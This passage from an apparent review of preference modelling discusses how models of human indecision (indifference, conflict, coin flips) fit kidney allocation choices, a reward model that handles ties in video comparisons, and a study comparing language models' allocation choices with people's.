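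Knowing the features is another strong assumption. Flanigan and Si assume that each priority can be judged one case at a time, but some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, a rater might want a chatbot to be blunt with about half of its users. Whether reply A or reply B serves that goal better depends on what the chatbot does in its other conversations. Elsewhere in the paper, they prove that forced pairwise comparisons can reveal nothing about such a priority, however many answers a developer collects.

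### Models of indecision and real answers

Unlike Flanigan and Si, McElfresh and colleagues fitted their models to people's choices, using the kidney answers described earlier. In these models, each possible answer has a score, and its probability rises with that score. In the rule where people flip a coin when the patients are close, the score for picking a patient is that patient's lead in utility, and the score for flipping is a constant. Flanigan and Si compare indifference in their own model to the McElfresh rule for two low-scoring options, and conflict to a mixture of the rules for two high scores and two close scores. The main difference is that McElfresh and colleagues start with an overall score for each patient, while Flanigan and Si explain indecision by the priorities behind the scores.

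The rules fit real people much less closely than simulated ones. For a typical participant, the rule about close scores gave an average probability of about 43% to the person's answers on questions held back from the fitting, compared with about 41% for the standard logistic model and 33% for guessing evenly among the three possible answers. More answers from each person might improve these figures. But when the researchers pooled answers from 100 people, a neural network predicted new answers better than any of the five rules, which suggests that the rules missed some regularity in how people decide.

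McElfresh and colleagues also fitted these rules to people who had to pick a patient. The rule about close scores gave a typical probability of about 63% to each new answer, versus 58% for the standard model, but the opposite rule, which makes people undecided when the scores are far apart, did equally well. Forced choices may contain traces of indecision, but this comparison could not identify which kind. The rule about two high scores was the best fit for 22 of 106 people who could flip a coin, but for only 1 of 132 who could not. People may use a different rule when they cannot flip a coin, or the assumptions about forced answers may be wrong.

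*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of AI-generated videos. The ordinary Bradley–Terry method often gave tied videos quite different scores. A formula with a separate probability for ties kept their scores close while preserving large gaps between clear winners and losers. The formula is designed to do this, so the result does not show that people who called two videos tied thought they were equally good.

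Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro kidney allocation questions from earlier human studies. In one set of forced choices, people went against the majority in 17% of answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. The models also seldom chose a coin flip when it was an option. Training them on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but still not in the same pattern as people.
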